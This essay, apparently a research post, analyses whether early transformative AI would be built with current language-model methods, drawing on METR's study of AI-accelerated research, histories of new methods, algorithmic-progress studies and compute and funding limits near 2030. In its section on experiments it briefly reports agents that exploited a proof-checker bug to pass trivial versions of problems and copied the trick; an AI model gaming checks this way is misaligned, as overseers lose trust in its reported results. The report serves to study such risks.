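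METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress at Anthropic doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, as The Indian Express also reports, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

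Benchmark scores can't show whether Anthropic changed its methods, since they would rise whether the gains came from better training data or a completely new design. METR's other evidence might have helped, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving competitors a roadmap. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from refining known methods.

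McCandlish also said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is the study's most relevant finding for q. It suggests that the AI systems of October 2026 were not yet finding successors to current methods on their own, though it doesn't rule out that they were helping people do so.

Anthropic's own index rates AI research tasks by how much of the work AI does, on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues report that more than 90% of the work was at or above the level called "AI collaborates", where AI does large chunks under close human direction. The share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But the index total doesn't distinguish between leading a project to speed up a training program and leading a search for new learning algorithms, since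 both would raise it.

The 26% is not enough evidence for Pistillo and colleagues' claim that the increase means companies are handing over important high-level decisions, including safety assessments. They also find that decision-making is the least automated part of AI research and that people still set the overall direction. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction. An agent in that position could invent a new method if a human asked for one, but it wouldn't decide by itself to abandon language models.

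Other figures are even weaker evidence about the search for new methods. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. The code figure mostly reflects engineering, and the OpenAI figure measures effort rather than results. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

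Estimates of the overall speed-up have tended to rise. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The documentation for Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model, gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher, Infobae explains, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. At least part of the rise therefore comes from better data, so we shouldn't simply extrapolate it.

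Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had objected that the company's previous argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

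This gradual acceleration affects the link even before AI can do research alone. If it mainly helps work on current methods, it makes them more likely to win. In the probability model, doubling only the current route's success rate raises its share of arrivals within five years from 57% to 74% when the lead time is one year. If AI helps the search for new methods equally, both routes run twice as fast and a six-year lead time takes three years. Current methods' share then falls from 100% to 78%. (Doubling the pace of research might not exactly double the chance of success, but the direction would be the same.)

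So far, AI probably helps current methods more than new ones. Companies use their agents mainly to improve the models they already have, and the results are easy to measure. This could change once agents cost little relative to the value of the ideas they might find. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, so it could put 300 agents on long-shot ideas by assigning 1% of them. Those agents would still need computing power for their experiments, which is harder to spare.

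### Experiments, training runs and approval

A process with several stages can't go much faster than its slowest stage allows. Suppose that METR's twofold speed-up and the employees' twelvefold guess were both correct, and that every part of the work either went 12 times as fast or didn't speed up at all. AI would then have accelerated about 55% of the original work. Even if AI did that work infinitely fast, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2 to 2.2, unless AI also began to accelerate the rest.

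Some of the remaining delays come from waiting for people. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, the same sessions would take about a fifth as long. Companies have a strong incentive to remove such delays, and the incentive grows as the rest of the work gets faster.

Experiments are a harder limit to overcome. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run increasingly large experiments and wait for the results. A thousand more copies of a researcher could propose more experiments, but they would share the same chips. They might need fewer experiments if they chose better ones, though it is hard to say how much that would save.

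Judging the results could also slow automated researchers down. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Automated researchers looking for new learning methods would have a similar problem, because a large search might find methods that do well on the tests without being better. Checking for this would take more experiments.

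Training runs also take calendar time. METR's report lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. The runs may have overlapped, so we can't infer from these dates how long each one took. But if a successor needed four consecutive runs of increasing size, each lasting about six weeks, scaling it up would take around six months.

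Suppose again that transformative AI comes one year after automated research, that discovery is ten times as fast as with humans, and that scaling up a new method always takes six months. The automated researchers then have only the first six months to discover the method, so q is 33%. If a shortage of computation also limits discovery to three times the human pace, q falls to 11%. These limits make a quick change of method less likely, but don't rule it out.

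These limits also slow down work on current methods, which gives the search for a successor more time. If transformative AI arrived in two years instead of one, the 11% would become 30%. A limit favors current methods only if it slows new methods more. The need to scale up probably does, since a new method must go through stages that language models have already passed. A shortage of computation could have the opposite effect, because testing a small improvement to a frontier model may require training near full scale, while researchers can at least explore a new idea on a small network. If Byrnes is right that training a human-level AGI takes only a gaming graphics card, neither limit would delay a successor much.

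METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several obstacles, so outsiders can do little to improve on METR's conclusion.

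For now, people also approve the most expensive training runs. A company would probably have to approve several before a successor replaced its language models, so some of its staff should know about the change months in advance. Safety researchers elsewhere might not, since Anthropic has already withheld the details of what is speeding up its research. If companies let AI agents approve large training runs too, even their own staff might get much less warning.

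## How long new methods have taken to reach the frontier

In the probability model's worked example, early arrival is strong evidence for current methods only if new methods have a long lead time. Many disagreements about early arrival begin with how long that lead time is, and the history of AI offers some evidence.

The table lists five methods that reached the frontier, with the earliest paper containing each method's central idea and the first frontier system that used it. The last column gives the time counted from a later paper or system that could equally well count as the beginning.

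| Method | First paper | First frontier system | Years between | Years from a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | about 1970 | AlexNet, 2012 | about 42 | 23 (from 1989) |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | 33 | 7 (from 2017) |
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | 3 | 2 (from 2018) |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 | 2 (from 2020) |
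| Training to reason | 2021 | o1, 2024 | 3 | 1 (from 2023) |

For backpropagation, the later start is 1989, when LeCun and others used it to train a network that read handwritten digits.

A mixture of experts is a network split into specialised parts, only a few of which process each piece of text. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trace the idea to 1991 and note that it was already useful in smaller models in 2017. Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture of experts. Earlier leading models may have used the method without their developers disclosing it, so it took at most 33 years to reach the frontier.

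The transformer has the clearest starting date, which Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives as 12 June 2017. GPT-1 is a possible later start. The end date is harder to choose. Counting from the 2017 date to ChatGPT instead of GPT-3 gives five years. But the original transformer paper already reported translations that matched or beat those of every rival system, so if being the best at one task counts as reaching the frontier, the transformer was there from the start.

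For human feedback, the table's earlier start date is 2017, when researchers used people's preferences to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. The later date is 2020, when a paper reported using the method to improve a language model's summaries.

There is no obvious first paper on training models to reason. Shah and colleagues cite 2021 work in which a model wrote several answers and the developers kept the best, and 2023 work that used a second model to score each step of a solution. OpenAI's o1 was the first major product trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months, and that reasoning training is now everywhere among frontier models.

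If we use the later starts, the median lead time falls from five years to two.

### Cases the table leaves out

Five cases is a small sample, and all of them are successes, whereas most proposed methods never reach the frontier. A method still in development is also evidence, because its lead time is at least as long as its age. LeCun's 2022 design, for example, is four years old and hasn't produced a frontier system. Leaving out such cases makes lead times look shorter than they are.

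Barnett catalogued a larger sample of 36 techniques behind two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them first appeared in June 2022 or later, so they took at most about two and a half years to reach these models. This sample also includes only techniques that were adopted, and most are smaller refinements that a company could add to a design it already had.

Most of the changes in the table also took place within deep learning. Human feedback and training to reason each added a stage to the training of language models without replacing anything. Under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, the field hasn't changed paradigms since AlexNet. The record is therefore fairly useful for estimating how long a replacement for the transformer would take to reach the frontier, but it includes at most one case like the larger breaks that some sceptics expect. Genewein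 and colleagues think that predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects is nearly impossible.

### When to start the clock

An October 2025 essay put the probability of AGI within seven years at less than 0.1%. Much of the dispute between Steven Byrnes and the essay's author came from where they started counting. Byrnes cited the seven years from GPT-1 in 2018 to the leading models of 2025. The author replied that deep learning took 41 years, from backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet (which the author dated to 2011), and acknowledged that the answer depends on the start, the end and the example.

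Applying each side's rule to the other's example shows how much the measured time depends on the starting point. GPT-1 also used backpropagation, so by the author's rule language models took 55 years to reach their 2025 level. Byrnes started from an early system of a recognisable kind. By that rule, deep learning started with AlexNet and took four years to produce AlphaGo.

Later in the exchange, Byrnes agreed that a method takes much longer than seven years to get from its *first* obscure paper to superintelligence. His claim was about the time after the *last* obscure paper, when the results are too impressive to ignore, and he allows 0 to 30 person-years for this stage. So the two were partly arguing about different intervals. For the time from a method's conception to AGI, Byrnes suggested starting from even odds of seven years or less. The author still thought so short a time extremely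 unlikely, but described that view as an intuition from watching the field.

A long interval between a method's first paper and its use at the frontier gives someone planning for 2029 little assurance that no new method will arrive by then. If the next method takes 42 years, as backpropagation did, one that reaches the frontier in 2029 began in 1987, and AI has plenty of ideas that old. In the probability model, a lead time delays new methods only if none of them is already far along in development. That assumption becomes less plausible the earlier in a method's history we start measuring.

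The planner needs to know a shorter interval, from when people who follow the field could recognise a new method as a serious rival to when that method leads. For the transformer this was about three years, since its results were impressive from the beginning. For training models to reason, it was between one and three years.

The lead time in the model ends in transformative AI, but none of these intervals does. The transformer is nine years old and hasn't produced it yet. If a successor overtakes language models when they are already close to transformative AI, the time it needs to overtake them is roughly the right lead time. But if it still needs a long development of its own afterwards, the intervals in the table are too short.

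### What a successor would inherit

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a successor to the transformer would advance faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and "we've already scaled up".

Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the larger model in the original transformer paper took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train. Shah and colleagues' figures imply about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than six years later. That is an increase of almost 900,000 times, or roughly elevenfold a year, while the largest training runs in AI as a whole were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the same increase would have taken nearly ten years. Transformers grew so fast partly because they were catching up with computing capacity that companies already had or could quickly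 buy. Alexander expects a successor to do the same.

New methods also start at a larger scale now. The developers of the transformer used eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for all the experiments in their paper. Barnett finds that the computation used to develop new techniques has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding techniques that needed almost none. If this continues, the typical new technique of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations to develop, which is within a factor of 10 to 100 of a frontier training run in 2025. Such a technique would need far less scaling up to reach the frontier than the transformer did in 2017. Techniques from small academic groups would still start at a much smaller scale.

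But scaling up involved more than buying chips. Nine of Barnett's 36 techniques spread a training run over many processors, and three of those date from the years between the transformer and GPT-3. By 2020, GPT-3 had shown what a very large transformer could do, and some of the two and a half years between it and ChatGPT went into learning to train such models with human feedback. Alexander's claim therefore seems mostly right about the first three years and less right about the rest.

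A successor could reuse some of this work. Most of the techniques for spreading out a training run would probably help with any large neural network. But at least seven of the 36 improve attention, the part of the transformer that compares each piece of text with the others. These would be nearly useless to a method without attention, and its developers would have to find their own equivalents. This supports Shah and colleagues' claim that a new paradigm couldn't use existing investments as efficiently, though the loss looks moderate for a new kind of neural network.

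Existing hardware can favour a new method over the existing one. Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time. Each step depended on the last, so chips that could do thousands of calculations at once were idle much of the time. The transformer processes all the pieces together, so it made better use of the chips that companies already owned. AlexNet's developers similarly used graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games.

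People who invent new methods also tend to design them for the hardware they have, so a successor within deep learning would probably run reasonably well on today's chips. This may not hold for the more distant possibilities that Genewein and colleagues mention, such as spiking neurons on specialised chips or analog computing. For those, companies would have to design the hardware and manufacture it in very large numbers, and Alexander's argument wouldn't apply.

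The participants divided in the same way over software. Byrnes argued that researchers now have far better tools than in 2018 for running large training jobs, storing results and coordinating many machines. Another participant objected that developers had optimised most of these tools for current methods, and that a different paradigm would run into its own bottlenecks. Byrnes agreed that only some of the tools would carry over. The essay's author accepted that general-purpose tools could help with almost any kind of computing, but doubted that software written for deep learning would be much use outside it.

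Two years seems a reasonable guess for how long a successor would take to go from a convincing result to a frontier model, if it is still a neural network and suits existing chips. With that lead time, the worked case gives about a 66% chance that transformative AI arriving within five years would be built with current methods. A method that needs new hardware could plausibly take six years or more, and current methods would then account for nearly all early arrivals. AI systems that do research could shorten both lead times.

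### Where algorithmic progress came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This steady rate suggests that new methods arrived regularly and that each slightly reduced the computation needed for training.

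Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models, replacing one component at a time with an older version, and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and the tested changes together made less than a tenfold difference, far short of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the whole period.

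Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. By extending these trends to the computation of leading models in 2023, they arrived at a total improvement of about 3,360 times, which is the product of three factors:

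- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7 from a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, which researchers published in 2022
- 2.6 from everything else they considered

Because the factors multiply, we compare their logarithms to find each one's share. The move to transformers accounts for 72% of the progress, and the rule for dividing computation accounts for another 16%. Both have larger effects at larger scale.

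The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters. Epoch AI describes an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues warn that they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. When they varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the progress. The exact figure of 352 is much less certain than the general finding that the transformer's advantage grows.

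Millidge (2025) instead argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress came from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At a small scale, the newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

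Patel and Han's results are largely consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment couldn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues didn't compare datasets. Both found that design changes since the first transformers have saved only a little computation. Patel and Han add that many of those changes were still valuable because they stopped very large training runs from breaking down.

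How fast a successor could catch up also depends on how much it benefits from existing work on data. Patel and Han found that the gains from data and from design were mostly independent, and that older designs also benefited from newer data. They tested only transformers, but if the same holds more widely, any successor that learns from text would benefit from six years of work on data. A brain-like system of the kind Byrnes expects would benefit much less, since it wouldn't learn mainly by imitating text.

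According to Millidge, reinforcement learning began to work for reasoning because language models had become good enough to sometimes succeed, which gave it successes to reinforce. The basic idea was decades old but had lacked a suitable model to apply it to. Other old ideas may be in the same position now, and they could reach the frontier very quickly once the missing part exists.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, smooth progress is poor evidence that methods are stable, because the measured efficiency of language models improved steadily while the field replaced its main design. They describe long stretches of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future gains may also depend on finding new architectures. Their study covers one such change in eleven years, or about 9% a year. This is close to the 8% discovery rate in the probability model, but a single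 event is compatible with a wide range of rates.

### Recognising a successor early

People may overlook a new method for years if its advantage appears only at large scale. In a small demonstration, Sanderson and colleagues trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They tested two changes to attention designed to make large models cheaper to run or better with long texts. In the smaller model, one change reduced training efficiency by about a third and the other by nearly half. In the larger model, the reductions were only 7% and 4%, respectively.

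A researcher who tested only the smaller model would probably have given up on both changes. However, the experiment covered only two model sizes, and neither change improved even the larger model. It shows that small tests can be misleading, but not how often they cause researchers to miss something important.

A successor to the transformer might be dismissed because it is less efficient in small tests. For example, a hypothetical new method might need eight times as much computation as a transformer in a test with 10¹⁸ operations, but its relative efficiency might double with each tenfold increase in scale. (In Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grew at roughly this rate.) The new method would then match the transformer at 10²¹ operations and be eight times as efficient at 10²⁴.

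However, further tests are now cheap. At Greenblatt's estimate of the price in 2025, a run of 10²¹ operations costs less than $1,000, which many university groups could afford, and one of 10²⁴ costs under $700,000, which any leading company could afford. Scale is therefore a much smaller obstacle to noticing a successor than it was in 2017, at least for methods that match existing ones within this range of compute.

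Tuning may be a bigger obstacle. Every training method has settings that researchers have to adjust, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took many years to learn how to scale transformers well. They cite a simple training algorithm that people long considered much worse than the standard one, until later work with better settings found only a very small gap. A new method would be compared with a transformer that thousands of people have tuned, so it could easily lose a comparison that seems fair, even if it would win after another year of work. Barnett adds that the first paper on a technique often leaves out the much larger experiments that later confirm it works at scale.

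The transformer was easy to notice. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the results in its first paper that it was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as the best alternatives, though people couldn't see in 2017 how much it would eventually achieve. DeepMind's failure to find a competitor is good evidence that none was about to take over if the next large change is like the transformer, but much weaker evidence if it is more like the invented example.

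Safety researchers could get early warning of a new method by measuring how its disadvantage changes as it is scaled up. A steadily shrinking disadvantage would show up well before the method led on anything. In the example, four runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations would be enough to show the trend and would cost about $750. A company that discovered such a trend first would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, so outsiders might not learn of the method until the company released a model built on it.

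## Whether progress with current methods will slow around 2030

In the probability model's worked example, the success rate of current methods drops from 8% a year to 3% after year five, which makes early arrival stronger evidence that transformative AI will be built with current methods. The usual reason to expect such a drop is that companies can't keep increasing their investment in AI at the present rate for much longer.

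The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) argues that limits on these inputs are likely to appear by 2030, possibly sooner, and that progress could then slow considerably if nobody has built AGI. A longer version, posted online in 2025, predicts that growth in computation will slow between 2028 and 2032. Its author gives roughly even odds to transformative AI by around 2030 and to a slowdown, but admits that the estimate for transformative AI varies between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

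If training runs grow more slowly, current methods are less likely to succeed in any given year, because companies try a smaller range of new sizes. Suppose current methods will work once a training run is large enough, and the size they need is equally likely to be any order of magnitude between 10²⁷ and 10³³ arithmetic operations. Companies that start at 10²⁷ and quadruple their runs every year reach 2 × 10²⁹ in just under four years, with a 38% chance of success on the way. If they haven't succeeded by then and growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, they have only an 18% chance of succeeding over the same length of time again.

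### What limits the inputs

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. They would then reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch thought this was feasible if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It estimated the largest run that each limit would allow:

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
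|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps of the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row reflects that some training steps have to wait for others, no matter how many chips a company owns. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

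Epoch's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing about 27 megawatts. The 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs to cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, which is a little over 1% of the average total output of US power stations in 2023.

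The US could probably supply that much, but the same growth couldn't continue for long. If runs kept quadrupling in size every year and chips kept improving at their past rate of 1.28-fold a year, a single run in 2034 would need about 570 gigawatts, more than the country's average output in 2023. Companies couldn't avoid this by training for longer, because Epoch had already assumed runs three times as long as today's. It doubted that runs would last more than a year, since developers want to adopt better techniques as these appear.

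Data is a softer limit. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. It also estimated that images, audio and video might triple the total. Models can also produce training data by solving problems with checkable answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, but less well for tasks such as business strategy, where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

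The supply of researchers can't keep growing at its recent rate either. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in early 2025. At that rate it would employ 3 million people by 2037. AI systems may make up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month, though the benefit to research could be growing far more slowly than use.

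### Where the inputs stand in late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published a year after the first study, projects that exponential growth in computation, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely continue to 2030. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, and Epoch AI's summary describes the possible bottlenecks as "likely to be surmountable". The report says the most credible reasons for a departure from trend include a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of AI research. Of these, automation would speed progress up rather than slow it down.

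The largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is 25 times the figure for GPT-4, or roughly fourfold growth a year between the two releases. Companies may well have trained larger models since then without disclosing it.

They have the sites to do so. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest now, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s around January 2028.

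If a company used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at a third of its peak speed, it could complete a run of about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. A run on Hyperion could reach about 2 × 10²⁸. The largest site would then have to grow about 2.1-fold a year for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ to be possible by the end of 2030, compared with 3.3-fold a year recently. Epoch's 2024 projection therefore still looks achievable, and even a fairly large slowdown after 2028 wouldn't rule it out.

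Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the shortages in 2025 were in advanced packaging, which joins a chip to its memory, and in the memory itself.

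The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. *AI scaling*, a collection of Epoch AI articles, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. But if these companies kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by about 2028. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply. They also have to serve customers with the same chips, and Epoch finds that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

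Money may run short at about the same time. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their cash from operations has grown about 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated in June that if these trends continued, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had almost reached that point by March. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $1.2 billion over the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

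The five companies are still profitable and can raise money from outside. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports. Smaller companies can raise outside money too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

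Outside investment delays the limit but doesn't remove it. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that investment grew 70% a year and the economy grew 5%, it would reach about 16% of GDP by early 2031. Investors might spend that much if AI were already transforming the economy, but they probably wouldn't otherwise.

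A slowdown matters more to the link between early arrival and current methods than its overall probability suggests, because the link depends on what happens to current methods if they haven't produced transformative AI by the early 2030s. In that case, AI will probably have earned less than investors hoped, and they will be less willing to pay for another tenfold increase. This isn't certain, since AI could be very profitable without being transformative.

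### Two-peaked timelines

People who expect a slowdown around 2030 often think that transformative AI will either come soon or take a long time. In the worked case with a six-year lead time, current methods give an 8% chance of arrival in the first year and 6% in the fifth. The chance drops to 2% in the sixth year, because current methods have slowed and no new method is ready. From the seventh year, new methods account for most of the chance, which rises to 7% and then gradually declines.

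The gap between the peaks is so sharp only because every new method in the model takes exactly six years. If that time varied and new methods were also rarer than the model assumes, the second peak would flatten into a long tail. A slowdown in inputs is enough to explain why the chance of arrival falls after 2030, but the chance can rise again later only if something else, such as a new method, starts working.

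Some forecasts have the first peak and the tail but no second peak. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on when people would create computer systems capable of subjective experience. Their median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures imply that, if no such system exists yet, the chance of one being created is about 3.5% a year in the late 2020s, 2.9% in the 2030s, 1.8% in the 2040s and 0.7% from 2050 to 2100. The experts' reasons included trends in scaling up AI.

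This is only indirect evidence about transformative AI, since a system could have experiences without changing the world, or change the world without having experiences. Medians can also hide disagreement. If half of a group expects success by 2030 and the other half expects it around 2060, the group's combined forecast has two peaks even though most individual forecasts have one, and the group's median estimates may not show either peak clearly.

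The dialogue that Tsvi published contains an argument for each peak. Abram gives even odds of self-improving AI by 2029, partly because he expects companies to change their training methods again. Tsvi thinks that a very capable mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that humans have few of them so far. A reader who finds both arguments plausible should expect AGI either within a few years or after a long period of discovery, with less probability in between.

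Someone at their debate suggested that fixing the weaknesses of language models might be like whack-a-mole, with a new problem appearing whenever researchers solve one. Abram replied that developers can try as often as they like, whereas in safety the first missed problem could be fatal. But each attempt takes computation and staff. Developers can make many attempts while both are growing rapidly, but fewer per year if growth stops, so Abram's reply is much stronger for the years before 2030 than for the years after.

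### What to conclude if 2030 passes

In the worked case with a six-year lead time, transformative AI that arrives within twenty years has about a 57% chance of being built with current methods. If it hasn't arrived by the end of year five (2031), that chance falls to about 30% for an arrival in the remaining fifteen years.

Some of this fall would happen without any slowdown. All arrivals in the first five years use current methods, so the share of remaining arrivals that use them falls once those years have passed. If current methods kept their success rate of 8% throughout, that share would fall from 70% to 54%. The right update in 2031 therefore depends on whether growth in computation has slowed. If it hasn't, current methods would still be slightly the more likely route.

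The strength of this evidence also depends on how large a run developers have tried by then. In the earlier example, where the run needed could be anywhere from 10²⁷ to 10³³ operations, failure at 2 × 10²⁹ rules out 38% of the range. If a recession or a war instead stops growth at 10²⁸, as 80,000 Hours warns could happen, failure rules out only 17% of the range, and the passing of 2030 is much weaker evidence that current methods can't succeed.

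A reader undecided between Tsvi and Abram can make a similar update. Suppose she gives each view a 50% chance of being right, and takes Tsvi's to imply a 5% chance of arrival by 2029. If nothing arrives by then, her confidence in Abram's view should fall to about 34%. That is a substantial drop, but she should still be far from certain that the short timeline was mistaken in principle.

If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, it isn't necessarily less likely to arrive in the following few years. In the worked case, the chance of arrival within five years is 33% today and 37% in 2031, because new methods will have had time to mature. If the discovery rate were 2% a year instead of 8%, the 2031 figure would be 21%, which is closer to what people mean when they say that AGI will come by 2030 or take much longer. But current methods would then account for 62% of arrivals in years 5 to 20.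 Someone who expects a long wait after 2030 must think that both current and new methods will be slow, so the wait alone doesn't show which will succeed first.

### Reasons to doubt a slowdown, or its effect

Better algorithms could keep progress going when growth in hardware slows. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in computation, this is equivalent to computation growing about elevenfold a year. If growth in computation fell to 1.5-fold and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the combined growth would still be about 4.2-fold a year, which is 60% of the present pace measured in orders of magnitude.

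But algorithmic progress would probably slow too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains grew with the scale of training, so smaller increases in scale would bring smaller gains. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and 80,000 Hours points out that the same limits could hold back automated research. A fall to between 30% and 60% of the present pace seems more likely than either extreme. The slowdown might also come late, since Redwood Research estimates that progress would slow two or three years after growth in computation does.

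On the other hand, companies are getting more out of the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity behind it grew 2.6-fold. If agents become useful enough as researchers, growth in the capacity to run them could partly replace growth in the human research workforce.

Earlier predictions that AI progress was about to stall have a poor record. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, GPT-4 could answer a question about this correctly. In 2024 many people said progress had stalled, just as training models to reason began to work. Analysts have also underestimated spending. Their consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion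 in July, according to The Next Web.

LeCun and other sceptics in 2024 were mostly wrong about what current methods could do, but the argument for a slowdown around 2030 rests on limits to power, money and chip capacity. A surprisingly capable model doesn't add another 500 gigawatts of power. However, predictions of how much companies would be willing to spend have been poor, and the date of a slowdown depends on that spending. The slowdown could easily come in 2033 instead of 2030, especially if AI revenue keeps growing fast.

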